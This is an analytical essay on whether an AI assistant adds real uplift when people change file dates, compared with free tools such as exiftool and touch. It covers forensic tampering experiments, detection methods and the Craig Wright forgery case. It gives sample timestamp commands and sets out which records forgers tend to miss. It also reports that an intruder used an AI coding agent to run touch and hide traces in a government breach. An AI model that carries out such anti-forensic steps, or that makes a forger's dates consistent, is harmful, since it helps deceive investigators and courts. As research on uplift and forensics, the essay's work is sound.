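# Does an AI assistant's help with changing file dates add anything to free tools such as exiftool and touch?

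## What can free tools do to a file's date, and what does "marginal uplift" mean?

A computer file carries several dates. The operating system records when someone last saved it, a camera writes the time a photograph was taken into the file, and a word processor records when the author began a document. People mostly use these dates to sort and find files, but sometimes a date matters in a dispute, where a contract or a photograph of a damaged car helps one side only if it existed by a certain day.

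Nearly all of these dates are easy to change. `touch`, a utility that comes with Linux and macOS, sets dates that the operating system keeps. ExifTool, a free program by Phil Harvey, edits dates inside the file. People also ask AI assistants to change dates. These are programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer questions in ordinary language and, in some versions, can carry out work on the user's computer. An assistant may decline if the request looks like preparation for a fraud. One objection to declining is that the person can then change the date in a second with a one-line terminal command. Whether that objection holds depends on what the command does and what the assistant would have added.

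### The places that hold a file's date

File-system timestamps are up to four dates that the operating system keeps about a file, outside the file's contents. The modified time updates when a program writes new contents, and the accessed time updates when a program reads them. The changed time, which Linux and other Unix-like systems keep, updates when anything about the file changes, including its permissions or other timestamps. The created time records when the file first appeared on that disk, so a copy of a ten-year-old letter can have a creation date of this morning. ExifTool's reference page *Extra Tags* classes all of these as "pseudo" tags because they are stored in the disk's directory rather than in the file.

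Embedded metadata consists of dates and other details stored inside the file itself. A JPEG photograph usually has three embedded dates: when it was taken, when it became a digital file (the same moment for a digital camera) and when a program last edited it. PDF files and Office documents also have embedded creation and modification dates. When someone emails a photograph, its embedded dates normally arrive intact, but the recipient's computer gives the new copy new file-system timestamps.

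A file's dates often disagree even when nobody has falsified them. For example, the ExifTool FAQ includes a sample listing for an ordinary picture. Its three embedded dates all fall on 31 October 2003, but its modified and created times in the file system fall on 5 October 2009, and its accessed time falls two days later. The picture is from 2003 and the copy is from 2009, so the file has no single date.

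Some applications keep a fuller history. A word processor may store tracked changes in the document. Git, which most programmers use to record versions of their code, gives each commit (a saved set of changes) two dates, one for when the change was written and one for when it was added to the project. Git takes both dates from the user's machine, so the user can choose them. But Git also computes an identifier for each commit from its contents, including the dates, and from the previous commit's identifier. Changing an old date therefore changes the identifiers of that commit and every later one, while colleagues' copies still have the old identifiers.

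Those colleagues' copies are examples of outside records, which are traces of a file's history kept where its owner cannot edit them. Other examples are a mail server's log and the revision history of an online document, which is stored on the provider's servers. The owner does have full control, at least in principle, over the file's file-system timestamps and embedded metadata.

### Correcting a camera clock

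Suppose a photographer comes home from a wedding and finds that the camera's clock was two hours fast. A picture taken at the ceremony at 14:10 has a capture time of 16:10, and several hundred others have the same error.

This is a standard job for ExifTool. Harvey, in *ExifTool*, the program's home page, works through the case of a camera whose clock fell back to 1 January 2000 when its owner put in a new battery in November 2005, which left every later picture wrong by 5 years, 10 months, 2 days, 10 hours and 48 minutes. He also gives the short form for a clock that is an hour out after the end of summer time. For the wedding, with the pictures in a folder called `wedding`, the same form reads:

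`exiftool -AllDates-=2 wedding`

`AllDates` stands for the three embedded dates, and the command moves all three back by two hours in every picture in the folder. By default, the program also keeps an untouched copy of each picture, with `_original` added to its name. The command does not correct the file-system date. ExifTool rewrites each file, so the modified time correctly becomes the current time. Harvey points this out and gives the extra argument that shifts the modified time too.

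The photographer could reach for `touch` instead:

`touch -t 202606131410 ceremony.jpg`

This sets the accessed and modified times of one picture to 14:10 on 13 June 2026. A file manager that sorts by modified time will now put the picture where it belongs. A photo album that sorts by capture time will still show 16:10, because `touch` does nothing to the contents of the file. The changed time, meanwhile, jumps to the moment at which the photographer ran the command. On common Linux file systems `touch` cannot set the changed time or the creation time. (The ExifTool questions page has it that Linux stores no creation date at all. That is out of date: ext4, the default on many Linux systems, does record one, though it offers ordinary programs no way of setting it.)

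The limits of the two tools look like this side by side.

| Date | `touch` on Linux | ExifTool |
|---|---|---|
| Modified (file system) | Sets it | Sets it on request; otherwise moves it to the present when editing the file |
| Accessed (file system) | Sets it | Cannot set it |
| Changed (file system) | Cannot set it; the system moves it to the present | Cannot set it |
| Created (file system) | Cannot set it | Sets it on Windows, and on a Mac that has the `setfile` utility; not on Linux |
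| Capture time in a photograph | No effect | Sets it |
| Dates inside a PDF | No effect | Sets them, but the old values stay in the file |
| Dates inside a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file | No effect | Reads them, cannot write them |
| Revision histories, Git commits, outside records | No effect | No effect |

The gaps in the right-hand column limit the claim that anyone can do this with one free command. The claim is true for photographs. It is true for PDFs only in a weak sense because, according to ExifTool's manual, the program alone cannot securely edit PDF metadata. The earlier values remain in the file, and one further command restores them. The claim is false for Office documents if ExifTool is the only tool used, though other software can edit them. Among the file-system dates, ExifTool can write the modified time but not the changed time.

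Anyone can make these changes without asking permission. ExifTool is free and runs on Windows, macOS and Linux, and version 13.59 came out in May 2026. Harvey notes, to reassure users about privacy, that it never makes an internet connection, which also means that nobody sees what a user asks of it. An assistant receives the request in words, often with the reason for it.

### A technique with a catalogue number

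Timestomping means changing a file's timestamps to mislead an investigator. It is entry T1070.006 in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods that intruders use against computer systems, maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. The entry, *Indicator Removal* (2020, last revised in May 2026), names `touch` and gives the options that set a file's accessed and modified times to a chosen value. An assistant that withholds the basic method is therefore withholding information that a public reference for defenders already provides.

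The entry lists nearly sixty intruder groups, campaigns and pieces of malware that have changed timestamps, including Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the SolarWinds intrusion. In most of these cases, an intruder wanted a malicious file to look as old as the files around it so that an administrator scanning the folder would overlook it. This is quite different from a tenant backdating a letter to a landlord. The list shows that the technique is common and well documented, but it does not give a success rate for intruders or anyone else. At least one item, the BitPaymer ransomware, can change a program's timestamp to help the criminals' own decryption tool find the file again, rather than to deceive anyone.

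MITRE says the technique "cannot be easily mitigated with preventive controls" because it abuses ordinary features of the system. Backup software, archive programs and photographers all need to set file dates, so a system that forbade it would break. MITRE instead recommends detection, which means noticing that someone has run such a command or that two records of the same date don't match. If nothing else prevents the change, an assistant's refusal doesn't duplicate another safeguard, but nothing stops the person from making the change another way either.

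### Marginal uplift

"Uplift" is the usual word in AI safety for the help that a system gives to someone who wants to do harm. The word "marginal" restricts it to the help that the person could not have had anyway. For false dates, marginal uplift is the rise in the chance that a deception succeeds when the assistant helps, compared with the same person using the next best source:

*u* = P(deception succeeds, assistant helps) − P(deception succeeds, assistant declines and the person uses the next best source)

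The second term is the baseline, which is what the person could do without this assistant, using manuals, forums, search engines, other assistants or a skilled friend. Comparing the assistant with nothing is an easy mistake, and it makes every true sentence the assistant produces count as uplift, including the name of the `touch` command. The baseline also differs between people. A system administrator's already includes everything in the table above, while someone who has never opened a terminal may have only a web search and an hour of frustration.

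The definition assumes that a person the assistant refuses will go on to the next source, but some will give up instead. If a refusal makes a would-be forger give up, it prevents more than *u* measures. Estimating how often that happens would require evidence about how obstacles affect behaviour. The formula measures only how much better the assistant is than its substitutes.

The event inside the brackets is "deception succeeds", not "the date changes", and either can happen without the other. The wedding photographer changes several hundred dates to more accurate ones and deceives nobody. A person can also deceive without touching a timestamp, by typing last year's date at the top of a letter and printing it. For a changed date to deceive, someone else has to look at that date rather than one of the other five or six, care about it, have no outside record that contradicts it, and believe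 it. Most of these conditions don't depend on the command that changed the date.

A little algebra makes the point more exactly. Let *c* be the chance that the person manages to change the date in question, and *d* the chance that the audience then believes it. The chance of success is *c* × *d*, and with a subscript 1 for the assistant's help and 0 for the next best source,

*u* = *c*₁*d*₁ − *c*₀*d*₀

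In an invented example, a person manages the change 95 times in 100 with a search engine and 99 times with the assistant, and the audience believes the result 30 per cent of the time in either case. Then *u* is 0.297 − 0.285 = 0.012, or about one extra deception in eighty attempts. If the assistant also gives advice that raises belief from 30 to 50 per cent, *u* is 0.495 − 0.285 = 0.21, more than seventeen times as much. Where one command can change the date, *c* is already near its ceiling, so any uplift has to come through *d*.

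Help with the change alone is worth more to someone who would be lost without it. If *c*₀ is only 0.5, that help is worth about 0.15 on the same numbers. This might describe a complete novice, or a file format that the well-known tools cannot write. *d* depends on the audience as much as on the forger. Advice adds little if the audience is a colleague who glances at a folder listing and may believe almost anything, or a court that has the recipient's copy of the same file and may believe nothing. The room for uplift is largest with an audience that checks some things and not others.

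The quantity *u* also excludes the damage a successful deception would do and the share of people asking who mean to deceive anyone. A rule for assistants needs to account for both. An assistant could give substantial uplift to a forger and still do very little harm by answering if hardly any of the people who ask are forgers.

### Four kinds of help

Requests for help with changing a file's date differ widely in marginal uplift (*u*), and much of the disagreement about refusals comes from treating them all alike.

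A bare command is a single instruction that sets a date with a standard utility, with no other advice. The two commands for the wedding pictures are examples. Harvey and MITRE both publish such commands, so the assistant adds almost nothing for anyone who can use a search engine.

An assistant helps more by finding the right field. A person can know that a date is wrong without knowing which of the file's dates the software is showing. In the ExifTool forum thread *Changing all dates (even FileModifyDate, FileAccessDate and FileInodeChangeDate)*, a user wants to shift every date, but the actual problem is a file manager that shows the time wrong by one hour. The reply explains that two of the dates are not writable, that editing the accessed time is pointless because opening the picture will change it again, and that the command must name the modified time separately. The questions page also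 explains that most phone and camera videos in the MOV and MP4 formats lack the capture-time field that photographs have, so a command that works on pictures can fail on them, and that shifting a date that does not exist in the file has no effect.

People do get stuck on this. One user comment that Harvey reprints on his home page praises an "insanely great tool with a long learning curve", and another, from Reddit, calls it gibberish. An assistant that asks what the person sees on the screen and picks the right field will often be faster than the manual, although the forum did answer the question. In the formula, the assistant's help raises *c* a little for most people and a good deal for a few, but it does not by itself make a false date more believable.

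Consistency help is advice or work from the assistant that makes the several records of a file's date agree with one another. Here the uplift can come through *d*, since many false dates are detected because records disagree. Consistency also matters to people who aren't forging anything. A photograph can store the same date in more than one metadata format, and software behaves oddly when they conflict, so an industry body, the Metadata Working Group, published recommendations for keeping them in step. ExifTool follows them on request. Even by default, when a user changes a date without saying which format to write, the program also updates any copy of that field elsewhere in the file's metadata to avoid contradictory values. So the free baseline already includes some consistency help, but only within a single file. ExifTool will not compare an invoice with the spreadsheet behind it and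 the email that went with it, and point out where they disagree. A person can do that comparison by hand, and an assistant that can read all three can do it in seconds.

Forensic-evasion knowledge is knowledge of what an examiner checks, used to avoid detection. Students of digital forensics learn the same facts, and some are public. MITRE's entry, for example, outlines the discrepancies that detection software looks for. An assistant might add judgment about which of the many possible checks applies to this file, on this system, for this audience. In the formula, that contribution falls almost entirely under *d*. When the person asking has just said that the date is false, this kind of help also has fewer innocent uses than any other.

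The borders between the four are not sharp. Someone might ask why a photo album still shows the old date after they used `touch`. Explaining that a photograph has embedded dates as well as file-system ones helps them find the right field, but a forger could learn from the same explanation that there is a second place to alter. Any explanation of how file dates work is probably of some use to a person with bad intentions, and it is available in any introductory text. The difference becomes visible when the request changes from getting a particular date right to making sure nobody can tell it was altered.

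### Telling a person the command and running it

Besides giving advice, many assistants can now act as agents, running commands themselves on a computer the user has given them access to. MITRE's entry lists one such case, the AI-assisted breach of Mexico's government infrastructure, citing an April 2026 report by Eyal Sela. The intruder had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, use `touch` to preserve files' original timestamps in an attempt to escape detection.

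It is hard to say how much uplift the agent gave in that one step. An intruder who can break into government systems with an agent's help can presumably run `touch` without one, and MITRE doesn't say whether the trick worked. The agent saved labour, but the saving is small for uniform changes because the free tools already work in bulk. One ExifTool command can shift the dates of every picture in a folder, and the program can also read a separate date for each of a thousand files from a spreadsheet.

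The difference is greater when the work varies from file to file. A person who receives advice still has to find the files, understand which dates they carry and apply the right command to each. An agent with access to the files can inspect them itself, and may go on to give a different kind of help without a new request. Asked only to set the date on a report, it may notice that the embedded date disagrees and correct that too, to be thorough. This is good service for the wedding photographer, but it also makes a forger's dates consistent in a way the forger never had to think of. The forger's next best source for that help is an afternoon of skilled work or another agent, rather than a web page.

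An agent with access to the files also has more information than an assistant answering a question about `touch`, which has only what the person chose to type. The agent may see a folder of correspondence with a lawyer, or several hundred wedding pictures whose timestamps are all exactly two hours fast.

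## How hard is it to make a false date hold up under examination?

The experiments on tampering with digital evidence test forgeries only against people with forensic training who already suspect one. Court records are a poor guide to success rates, because a forgery that fools everybody never becomes a forgery case. In a conference talk, Janine Schneider, a computer scientist at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, gave this as her reason for running experiments. Forensic Focus published the transcript as *Prudent Design Principles for Digital Tampering Experiments*.

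Her group ran seven of them between 2016 and 2021. Students forged digital evidence, the researchers mixed it with genuine material, and analysts tried to tell which was which. An overlapping group of researchers later observed how people falsify the order of events and studied why they find it hard.

### A website visit that never happened

Freiling and Hösch (2018), in *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering*, gave graduate students in a forensics course a disk image, an exact copy of a computer's drive. The computer ran Ubuntu Linux, and nobody had used it to visit a certain website. The students had to alter the image so that an investigator would conclude someone had visited the site during a set period and downloaded pictures from it. They could use any tool and change any part of the image, with no running system to record what they did.

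Thirteen students made forgeries, taking between 2 and 21 hours, with an average of just under 9. They then switched roles to become analysts, and each received one image, knowing it had an even chance of being a forgery. The eleven who finished the analysis correctly identified all six forgeries and four of the five genuine images.

In a talk transcribed in Forensic Focus' *How Trustworthy Is Digital Evidence?*, Hösch said that most analysts found the forgeries through log files, and that some forgers had forgotten to delete their scripts. One student deleted logs and filled the image with traps for the analyst. The tampering was fairly obvious, but proving it took longer than any other analysis. On average, the analysts needed about 11 hours to identify a forgery and six and a half to clear a genuine image. Each forgery still took less time to detect than to make, so the six that reached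 the analysts must have been among the more laborious ones.

In a second round, the students had to write a program instead of editing the image directly, and the researchers ran it on the machine with full administrator rights. Forging took more work than it had with direct editing, and the forgeries were easier to detect. The analysts identified both forgeries and all four genuine images.

Analysts therefore caught all eight forgeries, but eight is too few to show that forgeries rarely get through. If one in four normally did, analysts would still catch eight in a row about one time in ten.

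### A planted connection in a computer's memory

In *Tampering with digital evidence is hard*, Schneider, Wolf and Freiling (2020) tested tampering with main memory instead of the disk. Main memory holds a computer's working data and loses it when the computer is switched off, but investigators can save a snapshot first. In the experiment's scenario, police suspect a man of running a server that sells drugs, and a dishonest investigator plants traces in a snapshot from his laptop to make it look as if he connected to the server and administered it.

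Twenty-three students who had never worked with memory snapshots made forged ones. They took between 5 and 38 hours, with an average of about 15. Twenty-two students then analysed one snapshot each. They correctly identified all twelve genuine snapshots and eight of the ten forgeries.

The two students whose forgeries passed had spent more time on them than the other participants spent on theirs. Of the two analysts they fooled, one was the only participant who had not taken the introductory forensics course, and the other had skipped the forging exercise and spent only one hour on the snapshot. Analysts who caught a forgery spent more than six hours on average. A forgery can pass because it is good or because the examiner lacks time or training, and two cases are too few to separate these causes.

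The researchers also took the snapshots to a forensics conference in Oslo in 2019, where 66 people in 15 teams competed to classify as many as they could in 105 minutes. The five teams that produced usable data recognised 84 of 92 genuine snapshots and 75 of 91 forgeries. The professionals misclassified the other 16 forgeries, but half of those wrong answers came within about eight seconds of the team last opening the snapshot. These timings are unreliable because teams worked on several snapshots at once. Schneider and colleagues also found clear signs of guessing towards the end.

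### Removing evidence instead of adding it

Schneider, Düsel and colleagues (2022), in *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments*, reviewed the earlier work and added three experiments in which the forger had to remove the traces of a website visit. More forgeries passed in these experiments. Students missed 11 of 31 in the first attempt, and professional teams missed 20 of 54 in a second conference contest.

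| Task, with the year of the paper | Analysts | Forgeries recognised | Genuine images recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a website visit, editing the disk image directly (2018) | Students | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Add a website visit, through a program only (2018) | Students | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Add a connection to a memory snapshot (2020) | Students | 8 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Add a connection to a memory snapshot (2020) | Professional teams | 75 of 91 | 84 of 92 |
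| Remove a website visit, first attempt (2022) | Students | 20 of 31 | 12 of 12 |
| Remove a website visit, second attempt (2022) | Students | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Remove a website visit (2022) | Professional teams | 34 of 54 | 30 of 47 |

Schneider and colleagues distrust much of their own data, and they do not conclude from it that removal is easier than addition or that students are better examiners than professionals. In the first removal experiment, the students could not tell what counted as success, such as whether wiping the whole disk would do, and the researchers had to change the background story halfway through. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, the share of forgeries that passed fell from over a third to under a tenth. In the contest, the professionals gave 64 right answers out of 101, when chance would have given about 50. They were working against the clock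 for points, and some of them guessed.

The two leading teams in that contest disagreed about whether a perfect forgery is possible. One thought it wasn't, and the other thought it depended on how much effort the forger put in.

Schneider and colleagues conclude from all seven experiments that forging content alone is easier than forging anything that involves metadata, because changing one timestamp or reference makes it conflict with another, which then needs changing too. They suspect that a perfect forgery may be impossible once metadata is involved. Their conclusion is a judgment from experience, since no experiment compared the two kinds of forgery.

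These results also come from conditions that favour the examiner. The analysts had the whole disk or memory, hours to spend on it in the student experiments, and a warning that the evidence might be false. An insurer who receives one photograph by email has none of these. All seven tasks were also harder than backdating a single letter, which has fewer connected records than a browsing session. The forgers were students on a course, and Hösch suggested that a secret service, with more people, experience and money, might do better. The detection rates therefore apply to amateur forgers facing suspicious examiners. In many ordinary disputes, *d*, the chance that the audience believes the date, will be higher.

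### Reversing two events on a running computer

The 2018 and 2020 experiments showed that most forgeries failed, but not why. In *Understanding strategies and challenges of timestamp tampering* (2025), Vanini, Gruber and colleagues used questionnaires, logbooks and interviews to investigate the reasons. *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025) is a longer account of the same study.

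The participants were master's students in computer science on an advanced forensics course in autumn 2023. The exercise was voluntary and ungraded. Seventeen students started and ten finished, so the results describe those who persisted. The students had two weeks and planned to spend two to four hours a week, or four to eight hours in total. The researchers do not report the total hours worked.

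Each student received a copy of a Windows 10 computer that belonged to the fictional Albert A., in a world where pictures of rhinoceroses are illegal. At 19:37 Albert receives an email asking whether he has seen some "really hot material" about rhinoceroses. At 19:43 he opens a second email, which makes clear that the material is illegal. At 19:44 he searches for rhinoceroses and downloads several pictures, and at 19:51 he shuts the computer down. Albert claims he did not know the pictures were illegal when he downloaded them. The students had to play Albert and make it look as if the download came before the second email, a difference of a minute or so that bears on criminal intent.

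They had the administrator's password and could install any software, but they had to work on the computer while it was running. Vanini and colleagues call this live tampering, as opposed to the dead tampering of the earlier experiments, where students edited a disk image from outside. Live tampering is closer to what an ordinary person can do, but it is harder in one way, because the computer keeps recording activity while the forger works.

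All ten students began by moving one event and leaving the other alone. Half moved the email and half the download. Those who moved the email mostly did so because it involved fewer records. A download leaves entries in the browser's history and cookies, temporary copies of the pages, and the pictures themselves, and several students worried about making mistakes in so many places. One wrote that the idea was "to change as little as possible".

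The email had a different drawback, because the mail server it had passed through might still hold a copy with the true time. Three students left the email alone for this reason, even though nobody had consulted the server's record. One of them had first planned to change the email's time, because the browser looked like much more work, but then remembered the server.

Whichever event they moved, the students started with the program that had handled it, then turned to the records that Windows keeps about programs and files. Only a few went on to the deeper records of the file system. Most tried to keep the times they changed consistent with one another, but some made mistakes. One student accidentally gave every entry the same time, and others left some file-system timestamps unchanged. Another misused a tool and overwrote all the free space on the disk. Most had to change their plans.

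### Second-order traces and the tampering budget

Vanini and colleagues call an inconsistency in the altered data itself a first-order trace, for example a browser history that disagrees with the browser's stored copies of pages. A second-order trace comes from the act of tampering, for example a record that an editing program ran a few days after the events in question. On a running computer, almost anything a person does can leave a second-order trace, including deleting a record or checking whether a change worked. Nine of the ten students checked their work, mostly to confirm that the new value had taken effect.

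All ten students knew about this problem, and they dealt with it in three ways. Three took what the researchers call the clandestine approach. They chose their tools carefully to try to create few traces, then left most of the remaining traces alone. Two others took the tampering-focused approach. They concentrated on the records that supported Albert's story and did almost nothing about the traces of their own work. One of them wrote in the logbook that removing the rest "would be practically impossible and would continue indefinitely".

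The remaining students took a mixed approach. They tried to limit the traces, went back to remove the ones they had made, then tried to remove the traces of the removal, and so on. The student who took this furthest described a "chain of issues", in which solving one problem created many new ones and each round was harder than the last.

A small model shows why this can go on forever. Suppose that each correction leaves, on average, *r* new traces that also need correcting. Ten corrections then lead to 10*r* more, those lead to 10*r*², and the total is

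10 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …)

If *r* is one half, the sum comes to 20 and the forger finishes, but if *r* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit and the forger can never finish. The student's account of a chain suggests an *r* above 1 for that machine and that student's level of knowledge. Someone who knew more might have a lower *r*.

In practice, people give up long before they reach any limit. Vanini and colleagues use the term "tampering budget" for a person's limited resources, such as time and knowledge. The students used theirs on the records that were easiest to alter. Two left the Windows event logs untouched, one because nothing there seemed to point to the tampering and the other because they did not know where to look. Both considered deleting the logs but decided that this would look too suspicious.

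Vanini and colleagues infer that a forger with limited time and resources will probably fail to produce a perfect forgery. That seems right, but an imperfect forgery can still succeed. Examiners also have limited time, like the student who spent one hour on a memory snapshot, and a leftover trace does the forger no harm if nobody looks for it. The researchers did not measure how many of the ten forgeries an examiner would have caught, so their study provides good evidence of what makes forgery difficult but little evidence of how often it succeeds.

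### How the novices caught up

Of these experiments, this study also comes closest to providing evidence about AI assistance. Nine of the ten students prepared before they started, some by reading research papers and forums or looking over the available tools, and others by experimenting on the machine. To see what the students had learned, Vanini and colleagues gave them a list of records that Windows and its programs keep, and asked which ones they had known about at the start and which they knew about now.

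Four students had little experience of Windows forensics. Three of them learned enough to catch up with the better informed students, whose own knowledge hardly changed, but the fourth did not. The three had read the literature and learned in other ways, including running their own tests and asking AI tools. They learned mostly about the browser or email program they intended to manipulate.

A computer science student who knows little about Windows forensics can apparently learn which records matter within two weeks, while taking other courses. But the study doesn't show what the AI tools contributed, because it had no comparison group of novices working without them. Reading and testing might have produced the same gain. The tools also date from autumn 2023, about three years ago.

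The measure is rather weak. The students reported their own knowledge and answered both questions after finishing the task, so they had to recall their starting level, and some of the gain may come from doing the task. Recognising the name of a record also doesn't show that a student could alter it convincingly.

The three novices who caught up had reached a similar level of knowledge but used it very differently. The tampering-focused pair did almost nothing about second-order traces, while the student with the chain of issues did more about them than anyone else. Three people are far too few to support a general claim, but the pattern fits the idea that forgers have limited time and patience, and that knowing where the traces are doesn't help a forger who lacks either. An assistant that does some of the work might relieve that shortage more than one that only explains. Testing this would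 take a trial in which some forgers have an assistant, others do not, and examiners judge the results.

### What makes a record resist tampering

The students had much more trouble with some records than with others. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger, 2024) proposes seven factors for judging how far an examiner can rely on a record, and the experiment with Albert's computer suggested three more. The table lists all ten factors.

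| Factor | An examiner can rely on the record more when |
|---|---|
| Visibility | The user does not see it in ordinary use |
| Permissions | Changing it requires rights that the user lacks |
| Editing software | The computer has no program that can edit it |
| Signs of access | Nothing suggests that anyone opened it with such a program |
| Encryption | The user cannot get the key |
| Format | It is in a binary format that outsiders have not worked out |
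| Organisation | Its dates are in free text, which is harder to alter in bulk |
| Integrity checks | Software can verify the contents, as with a signed email |
| Implicit timing | Its position or serial number also indicates when it arose |
| Place in the system | It belongs to a deeper layer, which fewer people reach |

For the first seven factors, an examiner scores each record from 1 (little concern about tampering) to 3 (great concern). The scores cannot be added into a meaningful total, because a 3 for visibility is not equivalent to a 3 for permissions. They are structured opinions that nobody has yet tested against actual forgeries, and they are mainly useful for deciding which of two conflicting records to believe.

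In one worked example, an examiner needs to establish when someone plugged a USB stick into a Windows computer. Several records contain the time, and the owner of a home computer can open most of them and edit some with programs that come with Windows. The event logs are the hardest to falsify, because Windows includes a program for reading them but none for editing single entries. If the records disagree and the examiner knows nothing else, the time in the event logs is the best one to trust. Nearly all of these records are harder to change on a company computer, where an employee has no administrator rights, so the same file can deserve more trust there than on a home computer.

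Some records resist tampering better than others. Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger cite an earlier study of Windows which concluded that none of the records it considered was reliable alone, because a person can modify or delete any of them. Examiners gain confidence when records agree. On a scale by the forensic scientist Eoghan Casey, evidence is rated as stronger when several independent sources agree and those sources are hard to falsify.

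### How examiners find a false date

The most direct way to detect a false date is to look for dates that contradict each other. For example, a picture from a web page cannot arrive on a computer before the user has visited that page. In the 2020 experiment, one forger changed the times of some typed commands but not the start time of a related process, and the analyst noticed the contradiction. A forger has to think of every such connection, because an examiner can detect the forgery from a single one that was missed.

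The order in which data was stored is also evidence of time. Many databases number their entries as they arrive, and programs usually add new lines at the end of a log, so an entry dated earlier than its neighbours stands out. A file's position on the disk can also help, because some systems fill a disk in a predictable order. Examiners call this digital stratigraphy, since it resembles dating a find by the layer of soil above it. Participants in the 2023 exercise knew that sequences could expose them, and one mentioned this as a danger of altering the browser's records.

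A program that sets timestamps may write them in a form that the operating system would rarely produce, and examiners who know the program can recognise the pattern. They can also look for indirect traces, such as signs that someone installed or ran an editing program. These traces point to tampering even if the altered dates agree perfectly.

Outside records are the hardest for a forger to overcome, because changing the computer doesn't change them. Some records on the computer hold two times, one from its own clock and one from a clock elsewhere, and an unexplained gap between them suggests that someone changed the first. Earlier copies can also reveal changes. In the World Anti-Doping Agency's case against its Russian counterpart, the agency's examiners recovered old backups of a database and compared them with the later version to find what someone had altered.

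An examiner who has the whole computer and the power to ask a mail provider for its logs can use all of these methods. Someone with one file can compare only the dates inside it and whatever else they received.

### Innocent inconsistencies

An inconsistency is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the evidence. The one mistake that analysts made in 2018 was to treat an inconsistency as proof. A student who had spent longer than nearly everyone else on a genuine image found log entries showing that the computer had stopped synchronising its clock, and wrongly decided that this could never happen on a genuine machine. Hösch later said that the researchers still didn't know what had caused the entries, but that it wasn't tampering.

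Ordinary faults often produce odd dates. Unix-like systems count time from 1 January 1970, so a file may have that date because a forger was careless or because a program never filled in the field. *SoK* (2020), a survey of artificial intelligence in digital forensics, lists other reasons why recorded times mislead, including clock drift and normal system processes that overwrite timestamps. Program files contain a build date, and *Trouble With Time* (2026) describes how this can be wrong without any deceit. Some developers build software on a virtual machine that they restore each time from a saved state. If this also resets the clock to the saved time, programs built months apart can have the same date.

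It is hard to define what an examiner should look for. Schneider and colleagues told participants in their experiments to search for inconsistencies and later realised that they had never defined the term. Either a forger or the system's own activity may have changed a timestamp, and routine cleanup may have removed a missing file.

False alarms matter most when forgeries are rare. About half of the images in the experiments were forgeries. Suppose that only 20 out of 1,000 disputed files are false, and that an examiner performs as well as the professional teams did in 2019, when they caught 82 per cent of forgeries and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of genuine snapshots. The examiner would catch about 16 forgeries and wrongly accuse the owners of about 88 genuine files. A careful examination should do better than a contest, but even with one third as many false alarms, wrong accusations would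 outnumber correct ones.

Honest corrections leave traces too. The photographer bulk-edited the embedded dates in the wedding pictures to correct them. The files' modified times show that someone edited them after the wedding, and the computer may have a record that ExifTool ran. An examiner who found all of this would still need the photographer's explanation, or a guest's picture of the same moment, to find out that the new times are right.

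## What do court cases show about forged dates?

Craig Wright had more time and more at stake than the students who forged evidence in the experiments. He had years rather than a few weeks, and several lawsuits depended on the result. Wright, an Australian with a background in computer security, claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonym of whoever invented Bitcoin. In 2021 the Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), an industry body, asked the High Court of England and Wales to declare that he was not. Much of the case was about whether his documents were as old as they looked.

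Satoshi published the White Paper, which describes Bitcoin, on 31 October 2008. Anyone can read it and write something that resembles an early draft, so a draft supports a claim of authorship only if it existed before that day. Wright named 107 documents as his main evidence, and many appeared to be notes, drafts and business records from 2007 and 2008.

In *COPA v Wright Judgment*, the trial judge, Mellor (2024), called the evidence against Wright overwhelming and found that he had forged documents on a grand scale. In an appendix, the High Court's *Findings Regarding COPA's Pleaded Forgery Allegations* (2024), Mellor upheld every allegation of forgery that went to trial. Five came from COPA's original claim, twenty came from a later batch, twenty concerned documents that Wright produced in the months before the trial, and one concerned an email that he forged during it. These add up to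 46, though some allegations covered several related files and a few did not depend on a date.

Mellor thought that most of the forgeries were "clumsy". At least twice in cross-examination, Wright suggested that any forgery of his would have been far better made. In an earlier case, he had claimed expertise that few forgers have, testifying that he had worked in digital forensics, written a textbook on it and taught it at a police college.

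### How the dates came apart

Wright's methods included setting a computer's clock to an earlier date, editing metadata and removing later material from the text. Patrick Madden, COPA's forensic expert, detected the forgeries mainly by comparing records with each other.

One Word document had creation and last-saved dates in 2008 that were less than two days apart. Word also records the total time a document has been open for editing, which for this file was nearly 58 days. Wright blamed his unusual computer network, on which a document could stay open after its user had disconnected. Mellor accepted that this can produce a very long editing time, but the experts on both sides concluded that someone had manipulated the file.

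A second document, supposedly from November 2002, contained a June 2016 timestamp left by Grammarly, a program that corrects writing. The experts read the document's editing time as minus thirteen and a half years, though it could also be read as more than 8,000 years. Mellor's explanation was that someone created the document with the computer's clock set to 2002, reopened it in 2016 with the clock showing the true date, noticed the mistake and set the clock back.

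Records that had never been on Wright's computers exposed some of the forgeries. He relied on handwritten minutes of a 2007 meeting, which had no metadata to examine because the original was a sheet of notepad paper. Madden obtained the printer's proof of the notepad from its manufacturer. The proof dated from November 2009, and the pad first shipped in 2012. In another forgery, the figures in a journal article's footer dated the copy to 2008 but were slightly misaligned. Madden found the same article online with a 2015 date and the figures aligned, then reviewed more than 180 documents from the same archive to check which footer style it had used in which years.

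In April 2019 Wright said publicly that he could prove he had paid for Bitcoin's first web address because the bank would have kept the statements, adding, "I can't fundamentally change them". Two months later he emailed a colleague two screenshots that seemed to show the payment in August 2008. Madden established that the screenshots dated from 2018, when the bank's customers could no longer view records from 2008. A screenshot of a bank record lacks the protection of the bank's own copy because its owner can edit the file. Wright later admitted that the records were not authentic and said that an anonymous Reddit user had supplied them.

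By December 2023 the experts for the two sides had compared their views on 47 of the documents. Mellor (2023) recorded in a pre-trial ruling that they agreed 32 had manipulated metadata or were unreliable for other reasons. After months of work, the two specialists still disagreed about the other 15.

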